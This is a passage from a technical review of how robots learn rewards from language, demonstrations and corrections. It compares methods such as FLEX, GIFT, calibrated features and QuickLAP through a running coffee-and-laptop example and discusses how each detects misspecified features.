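The team tested the feature list from each stage on all five stages, to check for forgetting as well as generalisation. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept it. This suggests GENERALIZE usually broadened "laptop" as soon as the laptop came up, well before the phone made it necessary. The other methods needed more corrections, and their scores fell as corrections accumulated, because they collected spurious features, left old ones too narrow and overfitted to the latest scene. USF's scores fell too, even though it was free to make any kind of edit.

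These sequences guarantee that every kind of edit becomes necessary at some point. They can't show how often real complaints call for each kind.

### Twelve people, fifteen corrections each

Twelve participants, five of them novices with robots, then typed corrections of their own. Each participant used FLEX, ALGAE and MFE, one for each of the three tasks, in varying order. At each stage they watched the robot's current trajectory and a goal trajectory, typed a correction, and saw the updated behaviour at the next stage. After five stages they rated the method on seven-point scales.

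FLEX had the highest average on all five scales. The table gives the p-values for its lead, adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| Rating | FLEX against ALGAE | FLEX against MFE |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.035 | not significant |
| Understanding of intent | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| Robustness to unintended consequences | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| Ease of use | not significant | not significant |
| Collaborativity | not significant | not significant |

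Participants felt that FLEX understood them better than either rival method did. This was the only difference between FLEX and MFE that reached the usual 0.05 significance threshold. The study could easily have missed moderate differences, because it had only twelve participants and each of them used each method on a different task. It also left out USF, which had the best average score of the rival methods on the grid.

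It was unusually easy for participants to know what to say, because the researchers gave everyone a preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed them the behaviour it should produce. This keeps the conditions comparable, but participants never had to work out what they wanted or notice a problem without being shown the correct behaviour. They also gave no demonstrations, so nobody had to teach the robot both by demonstration and in words.

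They also watched a simulation, because some of the rival methods produced erratic arm movements that would have been unsafe on a real robot. To test the corrections with real movements, the team later combined them with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a physical Franka arm. FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence, while the other methods again got worse. This is good evidence that FLEX can handle the loose wording people use. But the learning took place offline, and nobody has yet tested the whole process with a person correcting a physical arm as it moves.

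### Preferences that are hard to say

FLEX needs features that people can name and code can compute. Its designers limit their claims to slow handling of rigid objects. They expect that fast movements or soft materials may need more than words, and that personal or counterintuitive preferences will cause trouble. The owner of the freshly painted wax apple could mention the paint, which ALGAE did not allow, but GENERALIZE would still have to infer whether the correction applied to this apple, all fruit or everything with wet paint. In their work on GIFT, Amin and colleagues warn that language models may vary the level of abstraction unpredictably.

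Some preferences fall outside the three kinds of error. A person may want the robot to avoid the laptop when it is carrying a full cup, but not care when the cup is empty. The feature and its generality are both right, but the feature's effect depends on the situation. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) handles this by passing each feature through a learned function of the state before weighting it. FLEX has no operation for this, and its ADD prompt discourages features that mix several types of object.

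People can also point out what matters by moving it. In FERRET, the method from *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges virtual objects until the motion is acceptable. If the person drags a laptop away from the arm, the path's length and the arm's posture stay the same, so only the laptop can explain the edit. Dragging the arm away from the laptop would change those too. In one test with a cup beside the laptop, none of the models could tell from movements of the arm that the laptop was the object to avoid, but one learned this from movements of the laptop. The researchers made all these edits themselves, so we don't yet know whether other people would find moving the laptop more natural than describing the problem in words.

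A sentence can also change the robot's motion directly, without any reward. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, convert a remark such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a brief push on the actions of a trained policy. After they moved a real robot's base, one such remark per failing run raised the robot's success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 in 30 to 30 in 30. But the robot only replays the correction, so a new task or a new shift in the setup needs a new sentence. The method also works only when the robot has the right target and plan but misjudges how far or how hard to move, because a push on the arm can't express a different target, such as "the other bowl". In simulation, the policies had the wrong target or plan for more than 70% of the instructions they failed.

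## Does the learned reward carry over to new objects and situations?

Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a bag for an art class by putting a paintbrush in it. The robot can learn a reward for bringing the paintbrush close to the bag. If the next class needs molding clay and there is no paintbrush in the room, the robot has no reason to pack anything, because its reward has no term for clay.

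This example comes from GIFT, in which Amin and colleagues use a language model to infer the person's goal. They describe two ways a learned reward can fail on new objects. It may capture the wrong goal, such as "avoid laptops" when the person wants to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage. Or it may be right about the training objects but give arbitrary values to others. ELEMENTAL's Ant variants don't test for either failure, because the robot relearned its reward in each one. FLEX's GENERALIZE operation broadens a feature after a person complains, whereas GIFT keeps the same features and weights and changes how the robot labels the objects.

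### Inferring the purpose

GIFT starts with maximum-entropy IRL, which fits a linear reward to demonstrations with the training objects. Separately, GPT-4o receives the demonstrations and reference trajectories from the same scenes, such as shortest paths. Both are given as named measurements, such as the distance between a banana and a scalpel at each time step. GPT-4o must list three possible motivations for the demonstrations, most likely first, and the measurements relevant to each. The motivations must refer to categories of objects, as in "avoid sharp objects near fruit" instead of "avoid scalpels near peaches." Another query turns the motivations into yes-or-no questions for grouping objects, such as "is this a fruit?"

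When the robot enters a new scene, GPT-4o receives the motivations, the questions, and lists of the old and new objects. It matches each new object to a training object that plays the same role, or labels it "distractor". The robot then applies the old reward as if the new objects were the old ones:

$$\tilde R_\theta(\tau'\mid\omega)=R_\theta(f_\omega(\tau')).$$

Here $\tau'$ is a trajectory in the new scene, $\omega$ is the inferred purpose, and $f_\omega$ swaps the objects' identities without changing the arm's movements.

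GIFT can also handle the phone that replaced the laptop in the FLEX example. If GPT-4o infers that the person wants to keep liquids away from things that water damages, GIFT treats the phone like the laptop, and the robot takes B with its old weights of (-5.2, -5.2).

How the robot treats a library book in the same spot depends on the inferred purpose. The robot treats the book like the laptop if the purpose is to protect things from water, but treats it as a distractor and carries the coffee over it if the purpose is to protect electronics. Demonstrations with a laptop fit both purposes, and GIFT has no way to express uncertainty or ask the person. Amin and colleagues leave those abilities to future work.

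### What the error bound covers

Swapping objects could distort the reward, so Amin and colleagues derive a limit on the distortion. Let $K(s,s'\mid\omega)$ be a similarity score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that two states are equivalent for the person's purpose. They assume that the learned reward is smooth in this sense: the more similar two states are for that purpose, the closer their rewards must be. In symbols,

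$$|R_\theta(s)-R_\theta(s')|\le L\,\big(1-K(s,s'\mid\omega)\big),$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the reward can change. Adding this up over the states of a trajectory gives

$$\big|\tilde R_\theta(\tau'\mid\omega)-R_\theta(\tau')\big|\le L\sum_t\big(1-K(f_\omega(s'_t),s'_t\mid\omega)\big).$$

If every new state is very similar to its stand-in, the swap changes the total reward very little.

The bound is less reassuring than it sounds because its left side compares the learned reward with and without the swap, and the person's true reward doesn't appear. In the coffee example, the phone is a full match for the laptop, so $K=1$ and the bound allows no difference between the two scores. But path A scores -5.2 without the swap, when the phone doesn't affect the score, and -10.4 with it. The algebra is correct, but the smoothness assumption fails because the learned reward doesn't treat phones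 and laptops alike, which is the problem GIFT is supposed to solve. Amin and colleagues say that a continuous similarity score could satisfy the assumption, but their implementation uses only 0 and 1, and they offer the bound as intuition.

### Four tasks with unfamiliar objects

In simulation, a Jaco arm carried a mug past water-sensitive objects, swept paper items away from a spill, packed a backpack and put things in a drawer. The backpack was for either art supplies or reading material, and the drawer was for either valuables or electronics. Amin and colleagues report more than 50 unseen objects in their abstract, but in describing the set-up they give that number as the total before splitting the objects into training and test sets.

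The experiments compared GIFT with three other ways of matching objects. One used the visual similarity of generated pictures, and another used the similarity of text descriptions as measured by BERT, an older language model. The third gave GPT-4o the object lists without an inferred purpose. All used the same procedure to score trajectories after matching. The measure was win rate, as in the Masked IRL experiments, with 250 pairs of trajectories per scene.

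GIFT's win rate was about 20% higher than the next best method's on the backpack and drawer tasks, and about 7% higher on the mug and spill tasks. The gain was probably smaller on the mug and spill tasks because common sense is enough to connect a coffee spill with a phone. But GPT-4o can't use common sense to determine whether someone who packed a paintbrush wants art supplies in general or only things for painting, which would include watercolors but not molding clay.

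The comparison with GPT-4o alone may exaggerate the value of the inferred purpose, though. That baseline used GIFT's prompt, which repeatedly refers to motivations "provided above", with an added instruction to ignore those references. A prompt written for the baseline might have been less confusing.

Amin and colleagues also measured how similar the wording of the inferred purposes was to that of the true ones. The inferred purposes scored higher than a generic statement, "the human prefers to move objects", but that is easy to beat. "Pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies" would score as nearly identical on such a measure, though only the first includes the clay. The win rates are better evidence that GPT-4o usually found a useful purpose.

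### Toothbrushes and paper rings

For the backpack and drawer tasks, Amin and colleagues also chose objects that were likely to cause mistakes. Some had a name similar to a training object's, such as a toothbrush and a paintbrush, and some looked similar, like a broomstick. Others could belong to several groups. For example, a metal paintbrush could be grouped with a wooden pencil as an art supply or with a screwdriver as a metal item.

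GIFT rarely accepted an irrelevant object or rejected a relevant one. The picture and text methods made many more errors, even when Amin and colleagues used the correct test answers to choose the best similarity threshold for each. Both methods rate a toothbrush as more similar to a paintbrush than molding clay is, so any threshold loose enough to accept the clay also accepts the toothbrush. GPT-4o, when given no purpose, mostly erred by rejecting relevant objects.

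For the physical test, the team repeated the backpack and drawer tasks on a Franka arm and inferred the purposes from real demonstrations. Each method scored a small set of trajectories, each of which moved a different unfamiliar object. On the project page, Amin and colleagues list what each method chose:

| Method | Pack art supplies | Store valuables |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT | Molding clay | iPhone |
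| Visual similarity | Dish scrubber | Paper ring |
| Text similarity | Toothbrush | Digital clock |
| GPT-4o without a purpose | Salt shaker | Hand sanitizer |

The salt shaker is an odd choice for a model with common sense. If GPT-4o labelled every object a distractor, the trajectories would have had similar scores and the choice would have been nearly arbitrary, which would be consistent with GPT-4o's mistakes in simulation. GIFT also adapted when the purpose changed. It packed a notebook instead of an art supply when the person wanted reading material, and stored a headset instead of a bracelet when the person wanted electronics put away.

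These results show that purposes inferred from real movements can be good enough to pick the right object from a short list. GPT-4o received the objects' names as text, so the results don't show how well GIFT would work with a robot's own perception. Vision software that labelled the clay "grey block" would give GPT-4o much less information. In the simulated comparisons, Amin and colleagues ran the matching step ten times and kept the most common answer. This removes occasional errors but requires extra model calls in every new scene, and it can't correct a purpose that GPT-4o inferred wrongly from the start.

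An object also either matches a role fully or doesn't match it at all. A cheap calculator that takes the laptop's role gets the laptop's full weight, so the robot makes the same detour for both.

### When the cup is empty

GIFT doesn't help the person who wants only full cups kept away from the laptop, because the object stays the same while its importance changes. With a full cup, this person chooses path A 10% of the time, B 80% and C 10%. With an empty cup, only path length matters, and the person chooses A 88% of the time, B 11% and C less than 1%.

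If half the demonstrations use a full cup and half an empty one, the overall frequencies of the three paths are about 49%, 46% and 5%. IRL with length and closeness as its only features reproduces these frequencies exactly. Path A is now the most likely, so the robot carries full cups over the keyboard.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, address this with calibrated features. (HRI's *Schedule*, the programme of the 2026 human-robot interaction conference, lists the work as *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*.) A small neural network adjusts each feature according to the rest of the state before the reward weighs it:

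$$R_\theta(s)=\sum_i\theta_i\,\phi'_i\big(\phi_i(s),s\big).$$

The weights $\theta$ still represent the person's trade-offs, and the calibrated feature $\phi'_i$ represents how the situation affects feature $i$. For the coffee robot, $\phi'$ might multiply closeness to the laptop by how full the cup is, on a scale from 0 to 1. With weights of (-5.2, -5.2), the robot then takes B when the cup is full and A when it is empty. A and B tie when the cup is half full.

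To train the network, a person looks at two states and picks the one in which the robot better respects a feature, such as distance from the laptop. They can also answer that the two are equal, for example when the stove is off in both states and the arm's distance from it makes no difference. These "equal" answers teach the network which changes to ignore. The network fits the answers with the same formula that Bobu and colleagues used for feature traces.

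The method also learns the weights from comparisons, in which the person picks the state they prefer overall. It therefore uses no demonstrations or language model. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues expect that it could learn from demonstrations and that a language model could write the original features, but they tested neither.

### How many questions it takes

In the experiments, a simulated Jaco arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The experiments varied the block's weight, the cup's fullness, the utensil's sharpness and the heat of a nearby stove. Simulated people answered 100 preliminary questions when one feature depended on the situation and 300 when all three did. The robot then learned ten new preferences from further comparisons.

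The baseline methods learned a shared representation from the same number of preliminary questions, spread over 1, 10, 25 or 50 training preferences. With five or ten comparisons per new preference, calibrated features improved accuracy by up to 15%. They also matched the baseline methods with a tenth as many comparisons. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on the situation.

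Some of this advantage comes from the set-up. In the one-feature tests, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues specified for their method which feature depended on the situation, so all 100 questions were about that feature. The simulated people's true rewards also had exactly the form the method assumes. The count of comparisons excludes the preliminary questions, which are worth asking only if the person has several preferences to teach or the robot can reuse the answers in later tasks.

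The laptop, stove and person also never moved, so the experiments test transfer to new preferences and conditions, but not to new layouts or objects. Even with this fixed layout, the network sometimes failed to learn that a feature stopped mattering when the stove was off or the cup was empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to choosing the pairs at random, which can leave important conditions poorly covered.

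In one study, 12 people each answered 100 questions about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and another 100 about a stove's heat. They rated every calibrated version above the original feature, including one trained on 25 answers. Ratings levelled off after 50 answers. Participants judged the learned features in a graphical interface, so the study doesn't show whether a robot using them would behave better.

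The participants also disagreed with each other. Six had broadly the same preference about sharp utensils, and the other six described five variations on it. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. A language model that guessed the most common preference would have been right for only about half of them, so common sense alone is a poor way to infer this kind of context.

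FERRET, the method from *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, can learn a similar distinction from movements. Its designers moved the arm away from a laptop while it carried an open cup, then recorded an equal number of movements with a closed cup and marked them "no preference". This marking trains the feature to stay constant throughout each movement. The older feature-trace method, FERL, receives no information about whether the cup is open, so it learned to avoid the laptop with both cups. Two versions of FERRET that use graph neural networks made almost no error with the closed cup. In simpler tests, however, they learned to avoid an area around the laptop that was far too wide. They also rely on labels for properties such as "open" or "fragile", which the designers entered by hand.

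## Can the robot tell that its features are wrong?

A robot that notices a fault in its feature list can ask for help before it spills anything. Suppose the coffee robot again has path length as its only feature, with a fitted weight of about -0.28, so it plans path A. Some of the robot's own numbers give a warning and others can't, as the three paths show. (The arithmetic here is an illustration, not a published result.)

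The robot cannot tell that its features are wrong by checking whether the feature counts match. A completed maximum-entropy fit matches the demonstrated counts of whatever features are on the list, so at the best weight, the model's expected length is exactly the demonstrated average of 1.42.

If the robot instead compares the demonstrations with the path it would actually take, it finds a gap. Path A is 0.42 shorter than the demonstrations' average, and the only other path that a weight on length can make the robot choose is C, which is 0.58 longer than the average. A gap that no weight can close suggests that the feature list is wrong, but it doesn't show that the missing feature involves a laptop.

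The likelihood is more informative. With length as the only feature, the average log-likelihood is -1.09, barely better than guessing. Adding closeness to the laptop raises it to -0.64, the highest value any model can reach on these ten demonstrations.

However, a person who hardly cares which path the robot takes would also produce a poor fit. Four A's, three B's and three C's also have an average length of 1.42. For a linear reward, the likelihood depends only on the demonstrations' average feature counts, so this scattered set gives the same weight and the same fit of -1.09. Unlike this set, the original demonstrations agree with each other. If the length-only model were right, eight or more B's in ten would happen about once in 270 tries. That is strong evidence of a missing feature, but this test requires seeing the same path repeatedly, and no two movements of a real arm are identical.

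### What ALGAE, ELEMENTAL and FLEX check

ALGAE would usually detect the difference between A and B, but only because its stopping check uses the true features. Peng and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that, in deployment, a person would ideally judge whether the robot is behaving as desired. A robot could instead use its own features, and here it would find a difference of 0.4 in length. But if the demonstration differed from the plan only in the tilt of the cup, the robot would find no difference.

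ELEMENTAL does compare its own features, but the result depends on how random the trained policy is. If the policy chooses among the options with the probabilities that the maximum-entropy formula predicts, the lengths match and nothing looks wrong. If it always takes A, the lengths differ.

In their prompt, Chen and colleagues then tell the vision-language model that a large gap means IRL cannot match the feature as written, so the model may rescale, rewrite or discard it. For the coffee robot, that advice would apply to length, the only correct feature. The prompt also allows new features, and pictures of the detour might lead the model to add one for the laptop, but the gap would wrongly suggest that length is the problem.

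FLEX relies on a person to watch the robot and say when it does something wrong. This is the only one of the three checks that can respond to something outside the list without access to the true features. However, the robot has to carry the coffee over the keyboard, at least in simulation, before the person can object. A lack of objections is also weak evidence that the features are right, since a robot can take B for the wrong reason.

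### Asking whether any reward fits

Ordinary IRL asks which reward best explains the person. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, also ask whether any available reward explains them well. They add a number $\beta$ for how rational the person appears to be:

$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\tau)\big),\qquad \|\theta\|=1.$$

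At $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random, and the larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably they choose the trajectory with the highest reward. (This method uses a single $\beta$ for the whole list of features, while ASQ uses a separate $\beta$ for each feature to find the ones a person neglected.) Only the product of $\beta$ and $\theta$ affects the predictions, so the method fixes the overall size of $\theta$ at 1, and $\beta$ becomes the size of the ordinary weights.

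The robot calculates how probable each combination of $\theta$ and $\beta$ is, given the demonstrations. If the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every $\theta$, none of the robot's rewards explains the person's demonstrations, and the robot can stop and ask.

With length as the only feature, $\theta$ must be -1 or +1. The best $\beta$ is 0.28 for -1 and 0 for +1. Whether 0.28 counts as low depends on the feature's units, so Bobu and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a few simulated trajectories. A simulated person who cared only about length, with a weight of -5.2, would produce a $\beta$ of 5.2. By that standard 0.28 is very low, and the robot should ask.

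The same calculation for three different feature lists shows what the test can miss:

| Robot's features | Average log-likelihood | $\beta$ | Planned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | -1.09 | 0.28 | A |
| Length, closeness to apple | -0.64 | 6.8 | B |
| Length, closeness to laptop | -0.64 | 7.4 | B |

The test detects the missing feature in the first row. It doesn't detect that the apple is the wrong feature, because the apple happens to explain the demonstrations as well as the laptop does. Given only this scene, the second and third robots have equally good reasons to be confident.

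### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with 12 people, who guided a JACO arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot used three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 100.

When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with high confidence. The other two came too close to the laptop. Pooling all 12 gave a most probable $\beta$ of about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration, but the weights were still right.

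Next, people had to keep the cup away from their own body, but distance from the body was not on the robot's list of features. The robot correctly assigned low values of $\beta$ to every combination of weights.

The researchers repeated this request from a different starting position. Some people's paths now happened to avoid the laptop too, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. Other people took the shortest path that avoided their body, which the robot correctly found hard to explain. Given all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed fairly low, although avoiding the laptop was still the leading explanation. So the apple problem occurs with real people, and varied demonstrations reduce it.

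The last case was a false alarm, because people tried to keep the cup close to the table and the robot already had a feature for that. The code added up the cup's distance from the table at every step, so the ideal trajectory dropped straight to table height and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so the feature seemed to explain a single demonstration poorly, and the robot needed all 12 to identify it with reasonable confidence. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't tell from a low $\beta$ whether its feature list or its model of how people choose is wrong.

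These four cases show what can happen, but not how often. They also used only three features. The researchers warn that misspecification gets harder to detect as the set of possible rewards grows, because some reward will nearly always fit. This is a problem for methods that let a language model propose features freely.

### Ignoring a push it can't explain

The same team also used $\beta$ while the robot was moving. When a person pushes the arm, the robot works out how the push changes its known features, then finds the smallest push that would have had the same effect on them:

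$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2)}.$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the smallest equivalent push, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ measures how much people dislike effort. Pushing the cup straight down is an efficient way to bring it closer to the table, so $\hat\beta$ is high. If someone pushes mostly sideways, much of their effort doesn't bring the cup closer to the table, and they probably want something else.

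In recorded pushes from 12 more people, $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature they were correcting. Another 12 people then corrected a moving robot on four tasks, half of which involved a feature it lacked. On those tasks, a robot that estimated $\hat\beta$ ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that treated every push as reliable, while on the other tasks the two did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated $\hat\beta$. An example of such learning is the robot changing its height above the table when they had only wanted the cup upright.

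This is good evidence that the warning is useful during corrections. It makes the robot learn less from a push it can't interpret, which prevents some mistakes, but it doesn't supply the missing feature. A language model could then propose one, but the experiments didn't test this.

### What the theory guarantees

Even with the right features, IRL can also learn the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong link between rewards and behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which of these errors are harmless given unlimited data. Maximum causal entropy IRL, the later form of maximum-entropy IRL that handles random outcomes, can be wrong about how random the person is and still learn a reward that ranks all behaviours correctly. This guarantee covers no other error in the model. In theory, then, a merely careless coffee drinker is not a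 problem, as long as their carelessness has the form that the model assumes.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that small errors can lead to large mistakes. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behaviours the same way. For the usual models of noisy choice, two rewards can have a distance close to 1 and still produce arbitrarily similar behaviours.

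For example, weights of -0.01 and +0.01 on length express weak, opposite preferences, but the predicted probabilities of A, B and C differ by less than half a percentage point, so a slight error in the observed frequencies could reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate also find that if the robot is at all wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about what the robot's actions will do, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance at which two rewards have almost nothing in common.

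These are worst-case results, so typical errors could be much smaller. They also allow for a very wide range of rewards, and a short list of features might exclude the worst cases. But both papers assume that the true reward is among those the robot considers, so they don't directly cover the case of a missing feature. Skalse and Abate point out that if the set of rewards is restricted, somebody has to make sure it contains the true one.

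### The right name with the wrong code

Code can run without errors and still be wrong, so a feature called "closeness to laptop" may measure something else. In Chen and colleagues' humanoid example, comments in the second program give an assumed range of -1 to 1 for forward and sideways speeds, but the demonstration averaged 5.67 forward and 2.31 sideways. IRL can at least partly compensate for that mistake because it affects only the scale of the features, but not for code that reads the wrong number from the state.

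Even the example code in the prompts can mislead. The arm prompt in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* includes a function named for the distance to a book, but its value rises as the gripper gets closer. IRL will still give the weight the right sign. But if a laptop feature is written the same way, a person who reads "distance to laptop: -5.2" would reasonably conclude that the robot is rewarded for being near laptops, when it is actually penalized for it.

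The same function returns zero if no object in the scene carries the expected label. If the coffee robot's laptop feature fails this way, it is zero on every path, so the fit relies on length alone and $\beta$ drops to 0.28. That drop signals a problem, but the faulty feature's name makes the repair harder. ALGAE's prompt lists the names of the existing features and requests a different feature. FLEX checks whether the existing features already cover the complaint, and "closeness to laptop" appears to cover it. ELEMENTAL is better suited to this failure because its prompt instructs the model to look for errors in the feature code, including reading the wrong entry of the state.

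A worse case is code that reads the apple's position but labels it as the laptop's. This gives the fit in the second row of the table, with a high $\beta$, a perfect likelihood and a feature name that looks correct. The only clue is the weight of +1.9 on length, which rewards longer paths, and few people want the robot to take a longer path with their coffee.

A simple test in simulation would catch both bugs. With the robot's path held fixed, the feature should change when the laptop is moved and stay the same when the apple is moved. This test requires no demonstrations and no knowledge of what the person wants.

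The FLEX trials of the ADD operation come close to measuring how often a feature has the right name but the wrong code. But the error count includes unnecessary edits, omitted edits and wrong features, so it doesn't isolate these bugs.

### When common sense is wrong about the person

Those trials also used preferences that most people share, such as not getting burned on a stove, so their error rate is weak evidence about people who want something unusual.

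Suppose that, in the example of the freshly painted wax apple, the language model wrongly names the laptop as the relevant feature. The fit gives a $\beta$ of 7.4, so the robot has no sign of the error. Somebody then moves the laptop onto path B and leaves the apple where it was, and the owner still takes B, directly over the keyboard. The fitted model gives that choice a probability of about 0.2%, so this single demonstration is enough to alert the robot that its features may be wrong.

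Refitting the weights without changing the features would make things worse. With ten demonstrations from each desk, eight of them again B, the best weights are about +0.3 on length and +0.9 on closeness to the laptop. The average log-likelihood falls to -1.04 and $\beta$ to about 0.9. The robot now seeks out laptops and carries the coffee over the keyboard at both desks. The low $\beta$ matters more than the weights because it indicates that the robot should not act on them.

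The robot could ask the language model for another feature. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably write more reliable code, and might try a feature involving the apple after one involving the laptop had failed. But it would be guessing at a reason that the owner could give in one sentence, so a robot with a low $\beta$ should usually ask the owner first.

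## Is language for features and demonstrations for weights the right split?

Suppose the coffee robot has the right two features, length and closeness to the laptop, and takes path B. The person says, "Even further from the laptop." They want a heavier penalty on closeness. With the weight on length at -5.2, path C scores higher than B only when the weight on closeness is below -15.6. A robot running FLEX would probably find that its features already cover the complaint, refit the weights to the same ten demonstrations, and take B again.

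*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* starts its derivation with a correction that depends on the features and weights of both the person and the robot, then drops the weights. But the robot's path depends on its weights too, so people will complain about bad weights as well as missing features. The paper's case for the split is that a single demonstration fits many possible feature lists, while a person can name the right feature in a sentence. That is a good reason to use language for features, but it doesn't rule out using language for weights too.

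### Turning praise and criticism into weights

Sumers, Ho and colleagues inferred weights from ordinary chat messages, without demonstrations, in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020). They paired people in an online game. One player steered a robot for eight seconds per round, collecting coloured shapes worth between -10 and 10 points, but couldn't see their values. The other could see them and typed whatever feedback they liked.

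The method treats each message as a noisy measurement of the weights $w$:

$$\zeta = f^\top w+\text{noise}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the message's sentiment, a positive or negative number, and $f$ lists the features the message is about. "Good job" refers to what the robot just did, so $f$ contains that trajectory's feature counts. "Top left would have been better" refers to the objects in that corner. "I think Yellow is bad" names the feature directly. Linear regression then finds the weights that best explain the sentiments.

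Suppose the coffee robot starts with both weights at zero, takes path A and hears "Not a good move", which had a sentiment of -10 in the game. Path A has equal amounts of length and closeness, so with the settings from the game, both weights fall to about -9.6. If the person instead says that being near the laptop is bad, with a sentiment of -16, closeness gets about -15.7 and length stays at zero. The robot then takes the wide detour, C. The second message picks out the right feature and the right sign, but the size of the weight comes from how negative the wording is, and the message contains nothing about length. (By luck, the vaguer message leads to the better path, because equal weights make the robot take B.)

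Sumers and colleagues also built a "pragmatic" version, which assumes that a feature mentioned without sentiment, as in "pink circles", is probably good and that an unmentioned feature is probably bad. In live games with 148 new participants as teachers, the pragmatic version earned 42.8% of the highest possible score on average, compared with 34.7% for the literal version and 35.0% for a neural network trained on the earlier chats. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their score after each round.

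So everyday feedback can convey weights almost as well to software as to another person, at least in a game with a few easily named colours and shapes. The second pragmatic assumption suits a game about choosing what to collect, but it would be a poor one for the coffee robot, because people rarely mention that they want the cup upright.

Teachers also typed different kinds of feedback as the game went on. They first described which features were good or bad, then moved to praise and criticism as the learner improved. This resembles the split between features and weights, except that the teachers used language for both.

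### "Move farther from the stove"

A robot can't learn from praise what it should change. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had people watch one trajectory and type how it should differ, for example "move farther from the stove".

A trained neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, $\phi$, and a fine-tuned language model turns each sentence into another list, $\psi$. Each training example contains two trajectories, A and B, and a sentence describing how B differs from A. Training makes $\phi_B-\phi_A$ point in the same direction as $\psi$. Adding a sentence's numbers to a trajectory's numbers gives the numbers for an imaginary, improved trajectory.

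The robot learns from each sentence that the person prefers the improved trajectory to the original, which gives the direction of the preference. The person also chose this sentence over others they could have typed, so this improvement probably matters more to them than the alternatives. Someone who watches path A and asks for more distance from the laptop, when they could have asked for a shorter route, has given evidence of the relative size of the two weights.

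These sentences can still be consistent with a wide range of trade-offs. One person might have weights of (-5.2, -5.2), and another, who cares twice as much about the laptop, might have weights of (-5.2, -10.4). Both would most likely ask for more distance after watching A and a shorter route after watching C. Their demonstrations would differ more, since the first person takes A and C 10% of the time each, while the second takes C 26% of the time and almost never takes A. The method also pushes every sentence's list of numbers towards the same overall size, which makes it hard to treat "a bit farther" as a weaker request than "much farther".

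Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan, once by typing sentences and once by choosing between pairs of trajectories. They rated typing sentences 23.9% higher on average, and each answer took 11.3% less time, including the typing. Nine found sentences time-efficient, compared with one for choosing between pairs, but eight found choosing convenient, compared with six for sentences. Before the study, the team had to collect 321 trajectories of this one task to connect words with movements, and the model can't handle feedback about objects missing from that data.

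In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the robot choose which trajectory to show next, which raised ratings by another 8.31% compared with showing random ones. These results show that a sentence is more useful than a choice between two trajectories. Neither comparison included demonstrations, so we can't conclude that a sentence is also more useful than a demonstration.

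### QuickLAP: a push and a sentence together

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines language with physical corrections, which are pushes on the robot's arm or steering wheel during the task. A correction is quicker to give than a full demonstration but contains less information. The robot already has a list of features. The person speaks while pushing.

GPT-4o processes the sentence in two steps. It first marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. It then proposes a shift $\mu_i$ in each feature's weight, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The robot combines these with $\Delta\Phi_i$, the change in feature $i$ that the push caused:

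$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i+\mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2+1}.$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ measures uncertainty about the sentence. It is zero at full confidence, when the weight changes by exactly $\mu_i$, and very large at zero confidence, when the push determines the change. A larger $\Lambda_i$ keeps the weight closer to its old value. In the experiments, $\Lambda_i$ is about 1 for a relevant feature and about a million for an irrelevant one, so the weights of irrelevant features barely change.

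Suppose the coffee robot has weights of (-0.5, -0.2) on length and closeness, and takes A. The person pushes the arm onto path B, which increases length by 0.4 and reduces closeness by 0.8. Learning from the push alone adds these changes to the weights and gives (-0.1, -1.0). The penalty on length is now small because the detour happened to be longer, so the robot takes C next time. If the person also says "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o should mark only closeness as relevant, and the weight on length stays at -0.5. With a proposed shift of -0.6 and $\sigma^2=1$, the weight on closeness falls by the average of 0.8 and 0.6, to -0.9, and the robot takes B.

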